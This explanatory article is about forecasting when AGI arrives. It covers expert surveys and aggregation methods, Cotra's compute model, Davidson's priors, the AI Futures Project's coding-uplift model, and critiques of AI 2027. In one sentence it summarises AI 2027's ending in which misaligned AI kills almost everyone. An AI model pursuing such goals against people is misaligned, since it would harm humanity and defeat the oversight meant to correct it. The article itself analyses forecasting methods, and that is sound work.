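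The LEAP author defended the question because it let the institute reward accurate answers even though nobody can directly measure whether progress was "rapid", and argued that the results could be read as the probability that a scenario will be the best match. But after further criticism, notably from the blogger titotal, the institute changed its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. In both, it now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. LEAP's 2026 forecast of AGI doesn't have this problem, since LEAP asked for a probability and a year.

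The forum post's writer originally objected to the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and no scenario describes AI progress stalling. The writer suspected that this range would lead panelists to expect faster progress. The LEAP author answered that anyone who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. The writer replied that nobody can tell from a single version of a question how much its wording matters. AI Impacts found the gap between tasks and occupations only because it had asked about both.

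### Drawing a curve through three answers

Analysts can't directly average one person's "50% in 20 years" with another person's "30% within 20 years", so they first turn each respondent's three points into a full curve and then merge the curves. They also need full curves to compare rounds, because "within 20 years" meant 2036 in the first round and 2043 in the third. Adamczewski repeated both steps for the 2023 round, with several changes, to see how much the methods affected the published dates.

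The earlier analyses had fitted each respondent's answers with a *gamma distribution*, a lopsided curve somewhat like the lognormal. It has two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of a respondent's three points but usually not all of them.

Suppose a respondent gives 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. A gamma curve that matches the first two answers reaches 90% after a little over 50 years. The curve puts the chance of a wait longer than 200 years at less than 1 in 30,000, while the respondent put it at 1 in 10.

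Something similar happened to real respondents. One researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fitting method minimized the squared difference between probabilities, so it treated a move from 90% to nearly 100% as no worse than a move from 50% to 60%, even though the first removes almost all of the researcher's doubt. When a gamma curve couldn't match all three answers, the method tended to match two and fit the third poorly, and the third was always the 10% or the 90% point. Adamczewski estimated informally that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

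Adamczewski tried a measure of error that penalises false certainty more heavily, and more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Both improved the fit for individual respondents but had little effect on the merged curve. This may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, though Adamczewski admits to not fully understanding why the bad ones matter so little. The choice of fitting method is a concern for anyone using the curves to study individual researchers, but it doesn't explain much about the headline dates.

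### Merging the curves

The method of merging the curves has much larger effects. Averaging everyone's probabilities for a given date can produce a very different result from averaging the dates at which people reach a given probability.

Take two forecasters whose beliefs have the same lognormal shape as the invented forecaster's, with a sigma of 1, but whose medians are 5 years and 50 years. Their merged forecast is:

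| Method | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities at each date | 2 years | 16 years | 116 years |
| Average the dates at each probability | 8 years | 28 years | 99 years |

The two people's combined median is either 16 or 28 years, depending only on the direction in which we average.

When survey answers are averaged as dates, a few extreme answers among thousands can determine the result, because there is no limit on how late a date can be. In the 2023 round, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the mean was about 1,300 years. For FAOL, the median was 70 years and the mean was about 780,000. A single answer of "never" makes the mean infinite. The earlier analyses averaged probabilities, which can't go above 100%.

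But the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, barely reflects the difference between a small probability and a tiny one. Adamczewski illustrates this with two pairs of forecasts. In the first, one person says 1% and the other says 10%, which gives a mean of 5.5%. In the second, one person says 0.1% and the other still says 10%, which gives a mean of 5.05%. Making one forecast ten times smaller lowers the mean by only 0.45 percentage points.

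Some statisticians recommend the *geometric mean of odds* instead. To calculate it for two forecasts, we convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds together, take the square root, and convert back to a probability. For the first pair:

- A probability of 1% is odds of 1/99, and 10% is odds of 1/9.
- Multiplying them gives 1/891.
- The square root is about 1/29.8.
- Odds of 1/29.8 are a probability of 1/30.8, or about 3.2%.

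For the second pair, the odds are 1/999 and 1/9, which multiply to 1/8,991. The square root is about 1/94.8, which converts to a probability of about 1.0%.

| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

With this method, the group's forecast falls by more than two-thirds when the sceptic answers 0.1% instead of 1%. That is reasonable if the sceptic has good grounds for the lower figure, but a bad idea if the sceptic is overconfident or would have given a quite different answer on another form. Answers about extinction moved so far when the institute asked for odds that there is reason to doubt whether people's smallest probabilities accurately reflect what they believe.

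The geometric mean of odds also fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the group's result 0%, whatever everyone else answered, and a single 100% makes it 100%. If a group includes both answers, the mean is undefined. Many respondents to the survey answered 0% or 100%.

One possible fix is to replace extreme answers with milder ones, for example by counting everything below 1% as 1%. But the limit is arbitrary and greatly affects the result, so Adamczewski used this method only for exploration. The ordinary average behaved roughly like the geometric mean of odds with limits of 10% and 90%. Adamczewski found it odd to distrust every forecast beyond those limits, since half of the respondents had been asked specifically for their 10% and 90% dates.

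### Mean or median

Another option is to take the median probability at each date, which is the middle answer when the answers are ranked. Suppose three researchers give chances of 0%, 2% and 60% for an early date. Their mean is about 21%, but their median is 2%. For a much later date, they give 40%, 98% and 100%, so the mean is about 79% and the median is 98%. A curve of medians therefore starts lower than a curve of means and ends higher, which makes the group look more certain about when the event will happen.

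Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, for FAOL and for each of the four occupations he examined. It was strongest for FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, many researchers gave probabilities close to 0% and many others gave probabilities close to 100%, with fewer in between. The mean of these answers is a moderate probability that few of the researchers hold. The median can jump from one group's answers to the other's if a few people change their minds.

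Adamczewski chose the median mainly for convenience. It gives the same curve whether we take the median of the probabilities at each date or the median of the dates at each probability. For example, if most of an odd number of forecasters give at least a 50% chance by 2060, then most of them also have a 50% date of 2060 or earlier. The median also still works when people answer 0% or "a million years". These practical advantages don't show that the median is a better summary of what a group of experts knows.

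### One survey, three sets of dates

Adamczewski's other large change was to combine the HLMI and FAOL answers, with equal weight for each, into a single forecast of when machines will be able to do all human work. The results for the 2023 round were:

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, HLMI only | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Earlier method, FAOL only | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
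| Adamczewski, HLMI and FAOL combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's 20% date is 17 years later than the previous HLMI date and the 50% date is 26 years later, but the 80% date is 7 years earlier. The time between the 20% and 80% dates shrinks from 79 years to 55. The new analysis gives a higher probability that HLMI will arrive by about 2100, so a reader who compared only the 50% dates would be wrong to conclude that it is simply more pessimistic about AI progress.

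When Adamczewski applied the new methods to HLMI and FAOL separately, the 50% dates barely changed, so the move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from including the answers about occupations. The shift to an earlier 80% date must come from using the median, which gives little weight to the minority who think full automation may take many centuries. Including the answers about occupations can't have caused that shift, since FAOL's 80% date was 2843.

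Adamczewski rated each choice by how much it matters and how likely it is to be an improvement. Flexible curves are very probably better but make almost no difference to the totals. Combining tasks with occupations matters a great deal, and Adamczewski has moderate confidence that it is an improvement. Using the median also has a large effect, but Adamczewski's confidence in that choice is "very low". The mean of probabilities remains a reasonable alternative, so someone who prefers it can reasonably reject the 2103 date.

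Adamczewski is most confident about showing how widely the individual researchers' curves vary, a change that leaves the merged curve as it was. The earlier charts had a narrow shaded band around the average, which showed how precisely the survey had measured that average. Casual readers could easily mistake the band for the range of opinion, which was far wider. In the combined analysis, a quarter of the researchers' curves gave less than a 1% chance that machines would be able to do all human work by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

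Part of that spread comes from the questions, because the curves include answers about both tasks and occupations, in both formats. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject undefined or unstable and refuse to combine the answers. But the earlier analyses had already combined the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also conflict, so someone who rejects 2073 for mixing incompatible answers should also reject 2047. That would leave four separate forecasts from the 2023 round. The two for HLMI would have raw medians of about 2043 and 2063.

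## How does an argument or a model become a personal forecast?

Surveys record the dates that researchers give but not the reasoning behind them. A few forecasters have published their reasoning in enough detail for readers to follow it from the first assumption to the final probability. Ajeya Cotra started from how much computing a human brain does, Tom Davidson from how long people have been trying to build AGI, and the AI Futures Project from how much AI speeds up programmers. All of them had to make choices that the evidence didn't settle.

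### Six estimates based on biology

Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI and when somebody could afford it. Astral Codex Ten describes the steps. Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, had estimated that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ basic arithmetic operations a second. Cotra settled on 10¹⁶ for an AI, guessing that engineers' designs would be about ten times less efficient than nature's.

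Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Cotra estimated how much in six ways and gave each a weight according to how plausible she found it:

| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network that finds out within minutes how well it did | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| The same, but within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| The same, but within years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
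| Everything one human brain computes while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Everything animals' nervous systems computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| Network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |

The weights listed there add up to 90%, and no formula produced them. The childhood estimate has a low weight partly because it barely exceeds the computing used to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model that was clearly not transformative.

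In 2020, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so a training run of 10³³ operations would have cost about ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. She also assumed that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of GDP. In her model, transformative AI arrives when that budget is large enough to pay for the training run.

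In a simplified version of the calculation, the amount of computing needed and the price of computing both halve every 2.5 years, so the total cost halves every 15 months. The budget then covers the 10³³ run in about 2040, at around $170 billion. A run that needs a thousand times more computing becomes affordable less than eight years later, as long as the budget can keep growing. Estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred quadrillion can therefore lead to dates only a few decades apart.

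In the full calculation, Cotra gave each estimate a wide range of dates and combined these ranges using the weights. If the estimate with a 30% weight implies a 50% chance by a given year, it adds 15 percentage points to the total for that year. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Scott Alexander tested how much the choices mattered by changing many of them at once. He raised the weight on childhood, dropped the 10³⁶ estimate, cut the maximum budget to 0.1% of GDP, and assumed that computing would get cheaper more slowly and algorithms would improve faster. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But this kind of test can't reveal a mistake in an assumption that every version shares.

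Yudkowsky objected to the treatment of algorithms. He argued that if progress simply halves the computing needed every two or three years, the methods of 2006 should have matched the best AI of 2021 when given about 50 times as much computing, which he considered plainly false. Mark Xu, a commenter, replied that each method benefits from extra computing only up to a point, and that new methods mainly raise that point.

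The history of computer chess partly supports both of them. Paul Christiano, who helped Cotra with the report, estimated that modern software would have let a team win the 1995 computer championship with one-fiftieth of the computing, while modern hardware would have made the computing far more than 1,000 times cheaper. By this measure, hardware mattered more. But no realistic amount of computing would make the 1995 software as good as 2015 software. A smooth trend can therefore depend on inventions whose timing nobody knows how to predict.

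### A forecast from almost no information

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson deliberately ignored how AI works. He asked what someone should believe if they knew little more than that people had tried to build AGI for several decades without success.

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) starts with a rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *n* attempts with no success, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). If each year since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field of AI, counts as one attempt, there had been 65 failures by 2021. The rule then gives a 1 in 67 chance, or about 1.5%, of AGI in 2022.

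The rule absurdly implies that the people at Dartmouth should have given themselves a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a much lower first-year chance, based on how often other ambitious technologies had succeeded and how long mathematicians had taken to settle famous conjectures.

If the first-year chance is 1/*m*, the chance after *n* failed years of succeeding within the next *k* years is *k*/(*m* + *n* + *k* − 1). For the 15 years from 2022 to 2036:

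| First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 19% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% |

Davidson's central estimate using calendar years was 4% by 2036, which corresponds to a first-year chance of about 1 in 300. (Epoch AI gives 4% as the first-year chance, but that would lead to about 14% by 2036.) When the starting chance is this low, the 65 years of failure make little difference, because someone who thought AGI was very hard would have expected decades of failure anyway.

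The answer also depends on what counts as an attempt. Davidson got 8% by counting each 1% increase in total research as an attempt, and 15% by counting each 1% increase in the computing used for the largest AI system. Research and computing were both growing fast, so these definitions give many more attempts before 2036. Davidson weighted the three definitions equally and got 8% overall. Beckstead started from that figure to reach the Future Fund's 20%. Davidson's overall probability reaches 10% in about 2044 and doesn't reach 50% until after 2100.

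The method leaves out everything people know about how close AGI is, so quoting "after 2100" as a prediction would misuse it. A forecaster has to add that evidence afterwards. Suppose someone starts from an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and judges that the progress since 2021 was five times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. The odds change from 8:92 to 40:92, which is a probability of about 30%. The "five" is a personal judgement, and it affects the answer more than most of Davidson's own inputs do.

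### Extrapolating the speed-up in coding

The AI Futures Project bases its model on recent measurements of AI. The model first relied on *time horizons*, which are estimated by the testing organisation METR. An AI has a 50% time horizon of two hours if it completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model extended the trend in these horizons until it reached the one that an Automated Coder (AC) would need.

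But that horizon is hard to determine. In the group's 2025 model, whose milestone was a somewhat more capable "superhuman coder", Eli Lifland set the required horizon at 10 years and Nikola Jurković set it at six weeks. In August 2026, the group added a method it prefers, based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the method tracks uplift minus one, the part that AI adds.

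Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates for a simple version were:

- Uplift is now 2, so uplift minus one is 1.
- Uplift minus one doubles every 5 months.
- An AC corresponds to an uplift of 20, so uplift minus one has to reach 19.

Four doublings take the quantity from 1 to 16, and another quarter of a doubling takes it to 19. At 5 months each, 4.25 doublings take about 21 months. Counting from August 2026 puts the AC's arrival in May 2028, if nothing slows development.

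Each number is based on some evidence, but none is a direct measurement. A METR study had found a current uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In a survey at the AI company Anthropic, employees' estimates averaged 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whom Kokotajlo trusts, privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. Kokotajlo used his judgement to combine these into an estimate of 2.

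The doubling time came mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The second survey was about an unusually strong model, and correcting for that raised the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought progress was slower.

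Starting from an uplift of 2, other inputs give these dates:

| Doubling time | AC at an uplift of 10 | AC at an uplift of 20 | AC at an uplift of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | July 2027 | November 2027 | January 2028 |
| 5 months | December 2027 | May 2028 | September 2028 |
| 10 months | April 2029 | February 2030 | October 2030 |

The doubling time matters more than the threshold, because a doubling time twice as long doubles the wait, while a threshold twice as high adds only about one doubling time to it. The starting point also has a large effect. With a 5-month doubling time and a threshold of 20, a current uplift of 4 gives a forecast of September 2027, while METR's 1.2 gives May 2029.

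The forecaster gets a probability distribution by also describing their uncertainty about the inputs. Suppose the doubling time has a median of 5 months, with a 10% chance of being under 2.6 months and a 10% chance of being over 9.5. (This range is invented.) If the other two inputs are fixed, there is an 80% chance that the wait is between 11 and 40 months, which puts the AC's arrival between July 2027 and December 2029. The full model runs thousands of times, each time drawing all its inputs at random from ranges like this, and counts how often the AC has arrived by each date. It also allows for changes in computing and for AI speeding up AI research.

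None of this tests whether uplift will keep growing in the same way. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, suggested that AI's poor judgement and unreliable motives, rather than limits to its technical skill, might hold companies back. If judgement and motives improve more slowly than skill, the trend could flatten before an AC arrives.

People who accept the same trend can still disagree about timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people with later timelines may expect just as much progress on tests of AI, but think the results are less informative about real work. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

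### From the model's output to a belief

A model's output is reliable only if the model is right, and the people who build it usually aren't sure that it is. In 2025, the AI 2027 model with Lifland's inputs gave December 2028 as the median for a superhuman coder. Lifland published 2030, mainly to allow for mistakes and omissions nobody had yet identified. In a December 2025 post, the AI Futures Project replaced that model with a better-tested one, and Lifland made a smaller adjustment, moving the median for an AC from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90% date from 2062 to 2085. One known omission was the possibility that AI companies would run short of useful training data.

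Halstead cut the August 2026 model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. This moved about ten percentage points from before 2030 to after 2035, which roughly doubled the chance of waiting past January 2035 and hardly changed the chance of an AC arriving between the two dates.

Adjustments like these can look arbitrary, but there is a systematic way to make them. The forecaster estimates how likely the model is to be roughly right and what they would believe if it weren't, then takes a weighted average. Someone might trust the model 80% of the way, and otherwise give an AC a 20% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. The results are:

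- 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% by 2030
- 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% by 2035

These match Halstead's figures, though Halstead didn't describe any such calculation. Writing out the calculation gives others something specific to dispute. A critic might accept the 80% but think 20% by 2030 is far too high if the model has failed.

Allowing for a model's unknown errors could move a forecast earlier or later. Halstead listed some reasons to expect an AC sooner, such as AI spending that had grown beyond what the model assumed. But a model of a long project is more likely to leave out an obstacle than a shortcut, which is a reasonable argument for adding time. The same argument applies to almost any forecast, so it doesn't help much in deciding how much time to add.

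In December 2025, the model gave later dates than Kokotajlo's intuition that an AC couldn't be more than five years away. Kokotajlo mostly followed the model but kept some weight on the intuition because it had done well over the previous decade. By August 2026, Kokotajlo had little reason to depart from the model and moved its date only one month earlier.

### Do authors get out what they put in?

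A forecaster who chooses the inputs and then adjusts the output can reach almost any answer. Yudkowsky suspected that the adjustable inputs in Cotra's 2020 report had let it arrive at a median, 2052, that already sounded reasonable. He cited "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that every forecast puts powerful AI thirty years in the future.

Astral Codex Ten shows how easy it is to get an exact date from a model with a joke about a Victorian scientist who expects people to reach space once they can build a ship as big as the Moon. The scientist chooses a doubling time for the length of ships that gives exactly 2052.

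The law is hard to test. Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts and found that it matched the law poorly. He got a better match, with a median of 25 years ahead, after leaving out all forecasts later than 2100, a cutoff he said he chose "super arbitrarily". Cotra's 32 years is close enough to thirty to raise suspicion, but that doesn't show she aimed for thirty.

The most detailed attack on adjustable inputs is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which titotal, a computational physicist, published in June 2025. Much of it concerns a curve to which *AI 2027* gave about 40% of the probability. On this curve, the AI's time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within that time, wherever it starts. A Reddit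 user changed the starting horizon in the whole model from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median was still 2035.

titotal also showed that the past data hardly limit the choice of curve. METR had 11 data points. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted them about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other reached only a few months. Using six curves, each with an argument for trusting some data points over others, titotal got dates for a superhuman coder that ranged from less than a year away to never.

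Another complaint was about presentation. The authors had described fitting a curve to AI scores on a set of research tasks to estimate when AI would match the best human. But the program used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves instead of the curve's result. Lifland said the curve had "informed" those dates. Readers could easily have thought the data played a larger part than they did.

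The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledges several mistakes, for which the project paid titotal $500. One programming error had made the median nine months too early. The project also fixed problems found by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few it had noticed itself. With Lifland's inputs, the corrected time-horizon version of the model gave November 2029 instead of August 2027. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

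They kept the accelerating curve, and now think they should have given it more weight. In their view, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so the curve must shoot upwards at some point. This supports some eventual acceleration, but doesn't show that each doubling takes 10% less time or that the acceleration has already begun.

A correction of more than two years is large for a forecast that was only about two years ahead. The corrected date is close to the 2030 that Lifland had published before the critique, which suggests, though from only one case, that Lifland was right to allow for unknown errors. Lifland couldn't have produced this match by tuning the inputs, because outsiders found the most important mistakes.

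The authors and titotal also disagree about what a model is for. titotal wants a model to have strong theoretical reasons behind it or a good match with past data before anyone bases a decision on it, and recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz traces much of the dispute to how closely a model should match past data, and thinks titotal sometimes demands too much.

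Lifland replies that people have to make decisions that depend on AGI anyway. Someone who goes to law school without considering AGI is acting as if it were far away. "Extreme uncertainty" doesn't settle what to do either, because it is compatible with very different probabilities. Spreading the probability evenly over the next 1,000 years puts the chance of AGI in the next ten at 1%, but giving some weight to the views of AI company executives makes it much higher. Lifland therefore thinks a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

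This is persuasive if the model can change its authors' minds, and there is evidence that it can, since Kokotajlo moved to later dates because of the December 2025 model. The group attributes most of the three-to-five-year difference between that model and its predecessor to better modelling of how AI speeds up research. Authors who were only choosing inputs to confirm their beliefs would have had little reason to move. But little of this change came from new evidence about AI, so uncertainty about how to build the model makes the dates uncertain by years.

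The same caution applies when several models agree. In August 2026, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident after being struck that extrapolations of uplift, time horizons and AI company revenue all gave nearly the same date for an AC. However, Kokotajlo had chosen the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project admitted that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their views. They had tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's result before setting the uplift inputs. It would be a stronger test if three people who hadn't discussed their timelines each chose the inputs for one method.

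### Ten opinions from one source

Most people never build a model, so they have to rely on someone who did. This is sensible, but it makes opinions hard to count. Suppose you give AGI by 2035 a 25% chance, which is odds of 1:3. You then hear a well-informed person say it is likely. You think such a person is twice as likely to say this if AGI will arrive by 2035 as if it won't. Your odds should double to 2:3, or 40%.

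Now suppose you hear the same thing from ten people. If each reached the conclusion separately, you should double the odds ten times:

| What the ten opinions are based on | Your new odds | Your new probability |
|---|---|---|
| One shared source | 2:3 | 40% |
| Three separate sources | 8:3 | 73% |
| Ten separate sources | 1,024:3 | 99.7% |

The conversations sound identical in all three cases. The last row is an extreme case, because even opinions that people form separately usually draw on some of the same evidence.

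Forecasters on Metaculus had the same median as Cotra's report, 2052, but Astral Codex Ten points out that they could have read the report, so it is hard to tell whether their forecast is independent support. The first large survey of AI researchers is better evidence in this respect because it came before the report. Its median was about ten years later than the report's.

Partial deference causes a similar problem. Suppose Ana gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2035 after months of study, and three of her friends would each say 20% on their own. They respect Ana, so each moves halfway towards her answer and says 40%. A newcomer who averages the four stated views gets 45%, but the average of what they concluded separately is 30%. The newcomer has unknowingly given Ana's opinion a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. Ana may deserve the extra weight, since she has studied the question longest. But the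 newcomer can decide that only if the friends report both their *independent impression*, which is what they would believe from their own reasoning, and their *all-things-considered view*, which takes Ana's opinion into account.

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests ways to say this in conversation. One person might say they put their own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought, got 2030, and don't know whether they accept its assumptions. Another might say they simply adopt Cotra's dates because she seems to have thought about the question most. A third might admit to having no view and not knowing whom to trust.

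Even people who build models partly defer to others. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project give some weight to researchers at AI companies who expect automated research sooner than they do. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* argues that if nobody at the companies expected an AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt one will arrive by then, so the fact that some do expect it should count in its favor. The group keeps the weight small because many other researchers have later timelines.

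A forecaster can also defer to others on a single input. Kokotajlo's corrected survey data pointed to a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would put the AC in November 2027. He raised the figure to 5 months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, and this moved the date to May 2028. Averaging Kokotajlo's forecast with Lifland's therefore counts part of Lifland's opinion twice.

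## If one year must be given, which should it be, and what does it hide?

A forecaster who has decided how far to trust a model and how far to defer to other people ends up with a probability distribution, but most people who ask want a year. The invented forecaster, with a median of 10 years and a sigma of 1, has three obvious candidates:

| | Years from now | Question it answers | Chance that the date passes without AGI |
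|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 3.7 | Which single year is the likeliest? | 84% |
| Median | 10 | By when is AGI as likely as not to have arrived? | 50% |
| Mean | 16.5 | How long is the wait on average? | 31% |

The mode suits someone who wins a prize only by naming the exact year, and even that person has less than a 7% chance of winning. It also moves oddly close to the present when the forecaster becomes less certain. If sigma were 2 instead of 1, the median would still be 10 years, but the mode would be less than ten weeks from now, with only a 2% chance of AGI by then.

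The median is the best guess for someone who loses the same amount for every year the guess is too early or too late. The mean matters when costs build up during the wait. A charity that spends $1 million a year until AGI arrives should expect to spend $16.5 million on average, even though it has a 50% chance of spending less than $10 million.

Many plans need a different date. Suppose a government wants to be ready for AGI, and each year of being unprepared is three times as bad as each year of being ready too soon. It should aim for the date by which AGI has a 25% chance of having arrived, which is about 5 years away. At that point, finishing a year sooner has a 25% chance of preventing a year of being unprepared and a 75% chance of adding a year of being ready too soon. These balance because being unprepared is three times as bad.

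The mean depends heavily on the distant dates about which forecasters know least. The latest 10% of the invented distribution accounts for almost 40% of the mean. If the forecaster moved 1% of the probability to a wait of 10,000 years, the mean would rise from 16.5 years to about 116, while the median would move by less than two months. If the forecaster gave any probability to "never", the mean would not be finite.

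The median avoids this problem by ignoring how late the latest dates are, so it can hide a large change in a forecast. Lifland's adjustment to the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model moved the median for an Automated Coder (AC) by only about 18 months, but it moved the 90% date by 23 years. Lifland's 10% date was mid-2027, so the 80% interval ran from five years before the median to more than fifty years after it.

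### Medians of successive stages

Forecasters often split a timeline into stages, such as the time until AI can do all of a company's coding and the further time until it surpasses people at everything. Adding the medians of the stages usually gives the wrong median for the whole timeline.

Suppose two independent stages run one after the other, and each is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has already lasted. If each takes one year on average, the chance that a stage lasts longer than *t* years is e^(−*t*), so its median length is 0.69 years. The chance that both stages are over within *t* years is 1 − (1 + *t*)e^(−*t*). That chance is only 40% at 1.39 years, the sum of the two medians, and reaches 50% at 1.68 years.

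| | One stage | Sum of the two figures | True figure for both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Median | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.68 |
| Mean | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A stage can finish at most 0.69 years ahead of its median but can overrun it by any amount, so a quick finish in one stage often can't make up for a delay in the other. The median total time is therefore not the sum of the two stages' medians, although the mean total time is the sum of their means.

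The error can amount to years. For example, Scott Alexander's medians for the arrival of AGI and for its later spread through office work add up to 2044. If the two waits were independent and their probability distributions had the same shape as those of the stages above, the combined median would be about 2048.

The lengths of the two stages may not be independent. If whatever speeds up one stage also speeds up the other, the sum of their medians comes closer to the median of the total. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, simulations with an early AC also tended to have a quick step from there to superintelligence. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this was right, because if coding automation comes late, a vast amount of computing power will have accumulated by then, and the remaining stages could be extremely fast. A forecaster has to judge how the stage lengths are related before combining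 their medians into one for the whole period.

Stories about the future have a similar problem, because their writers choose what happens one step at a time, and a series of most likely steps can add up to an unlikely story. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland gave the example of a very surprising event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely development will never include it, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52%.

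### The title *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story in which AI comes close to taking over coding in early 2027, passes the human level in the middle of that year, and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The story has two endings. In one, misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading American company slows down for a few months, and its AI turns out to be aligned.

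When the team began drafting in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. When they published in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland told AXRP that everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the most likely, and that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work.

The team was open about this. Scott Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Alexander explained that they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had roughly a 20% chance of moving even faster.

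The scenario itself was less clear. Its introduction mentioned that it was one of many possible futures, but also called the story the authors' "best guess" and gave their goal as predictive accuracy. Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't add a note there until 22 November 2025, explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

People still argue about whether the title AI 2027 was fair. One critic thought the authors should have chosen 2029 or 2030, between Kokotajlo's median and Lifland's, because if 2027 passed quietly, the public would dismiss them as people who are always wrong. Lifland replied that using the mode is fine if it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. Someone else thought it prudent to warn people about a serious risk that could arrive much sooner than they expect, even if the chance of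 that is below 50%.

The same person compared the scenario to a project plan. You might expect a project to take six months, but if you wrote out every step, the steps might add up to only four. The list leaves out the other two months because they are for delays you can't yet name. This is a good explanation of why a careful step-by-step story tends to finish before its author's median, which makes the story's date a poor guide to when its author expects the event.

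Yudkowsky thought the team had given up credibility for a short-term gain by choosing the title. Kokotajlo answered that they would probably have chosen another if Yudkowsky had objected before the launch. Kokotajlo's first choice in the team's vote had been "What 2027 Looks Like". In hindsight, he thought only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better than the title they used. Another participant doubted that a later year would have helped, arguing that nobody will hold the title against the team if AI has obviously changed the world by the end of 2027, and that a title with 2029 in it would have looked no better if it hasn't.

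The mode was a reasonable year to set the story in, but readers can't tell from a bare year in a title that it is a mode. By Lifland's own test, the authors also had to be open about the choice. They were open on Alexander's blog from the start, but took more than seven months to put an equally clear statement at the top of the scenario.

### The delay that newspapers reported

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that gave later dates than its old one. In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for the end of the world. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The business magazine Inc. wrote that an expert who had predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline. Inc. was wrong about the event as well as the forecast, since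 humanity survives until 2030 even in the scenario's worse ending.

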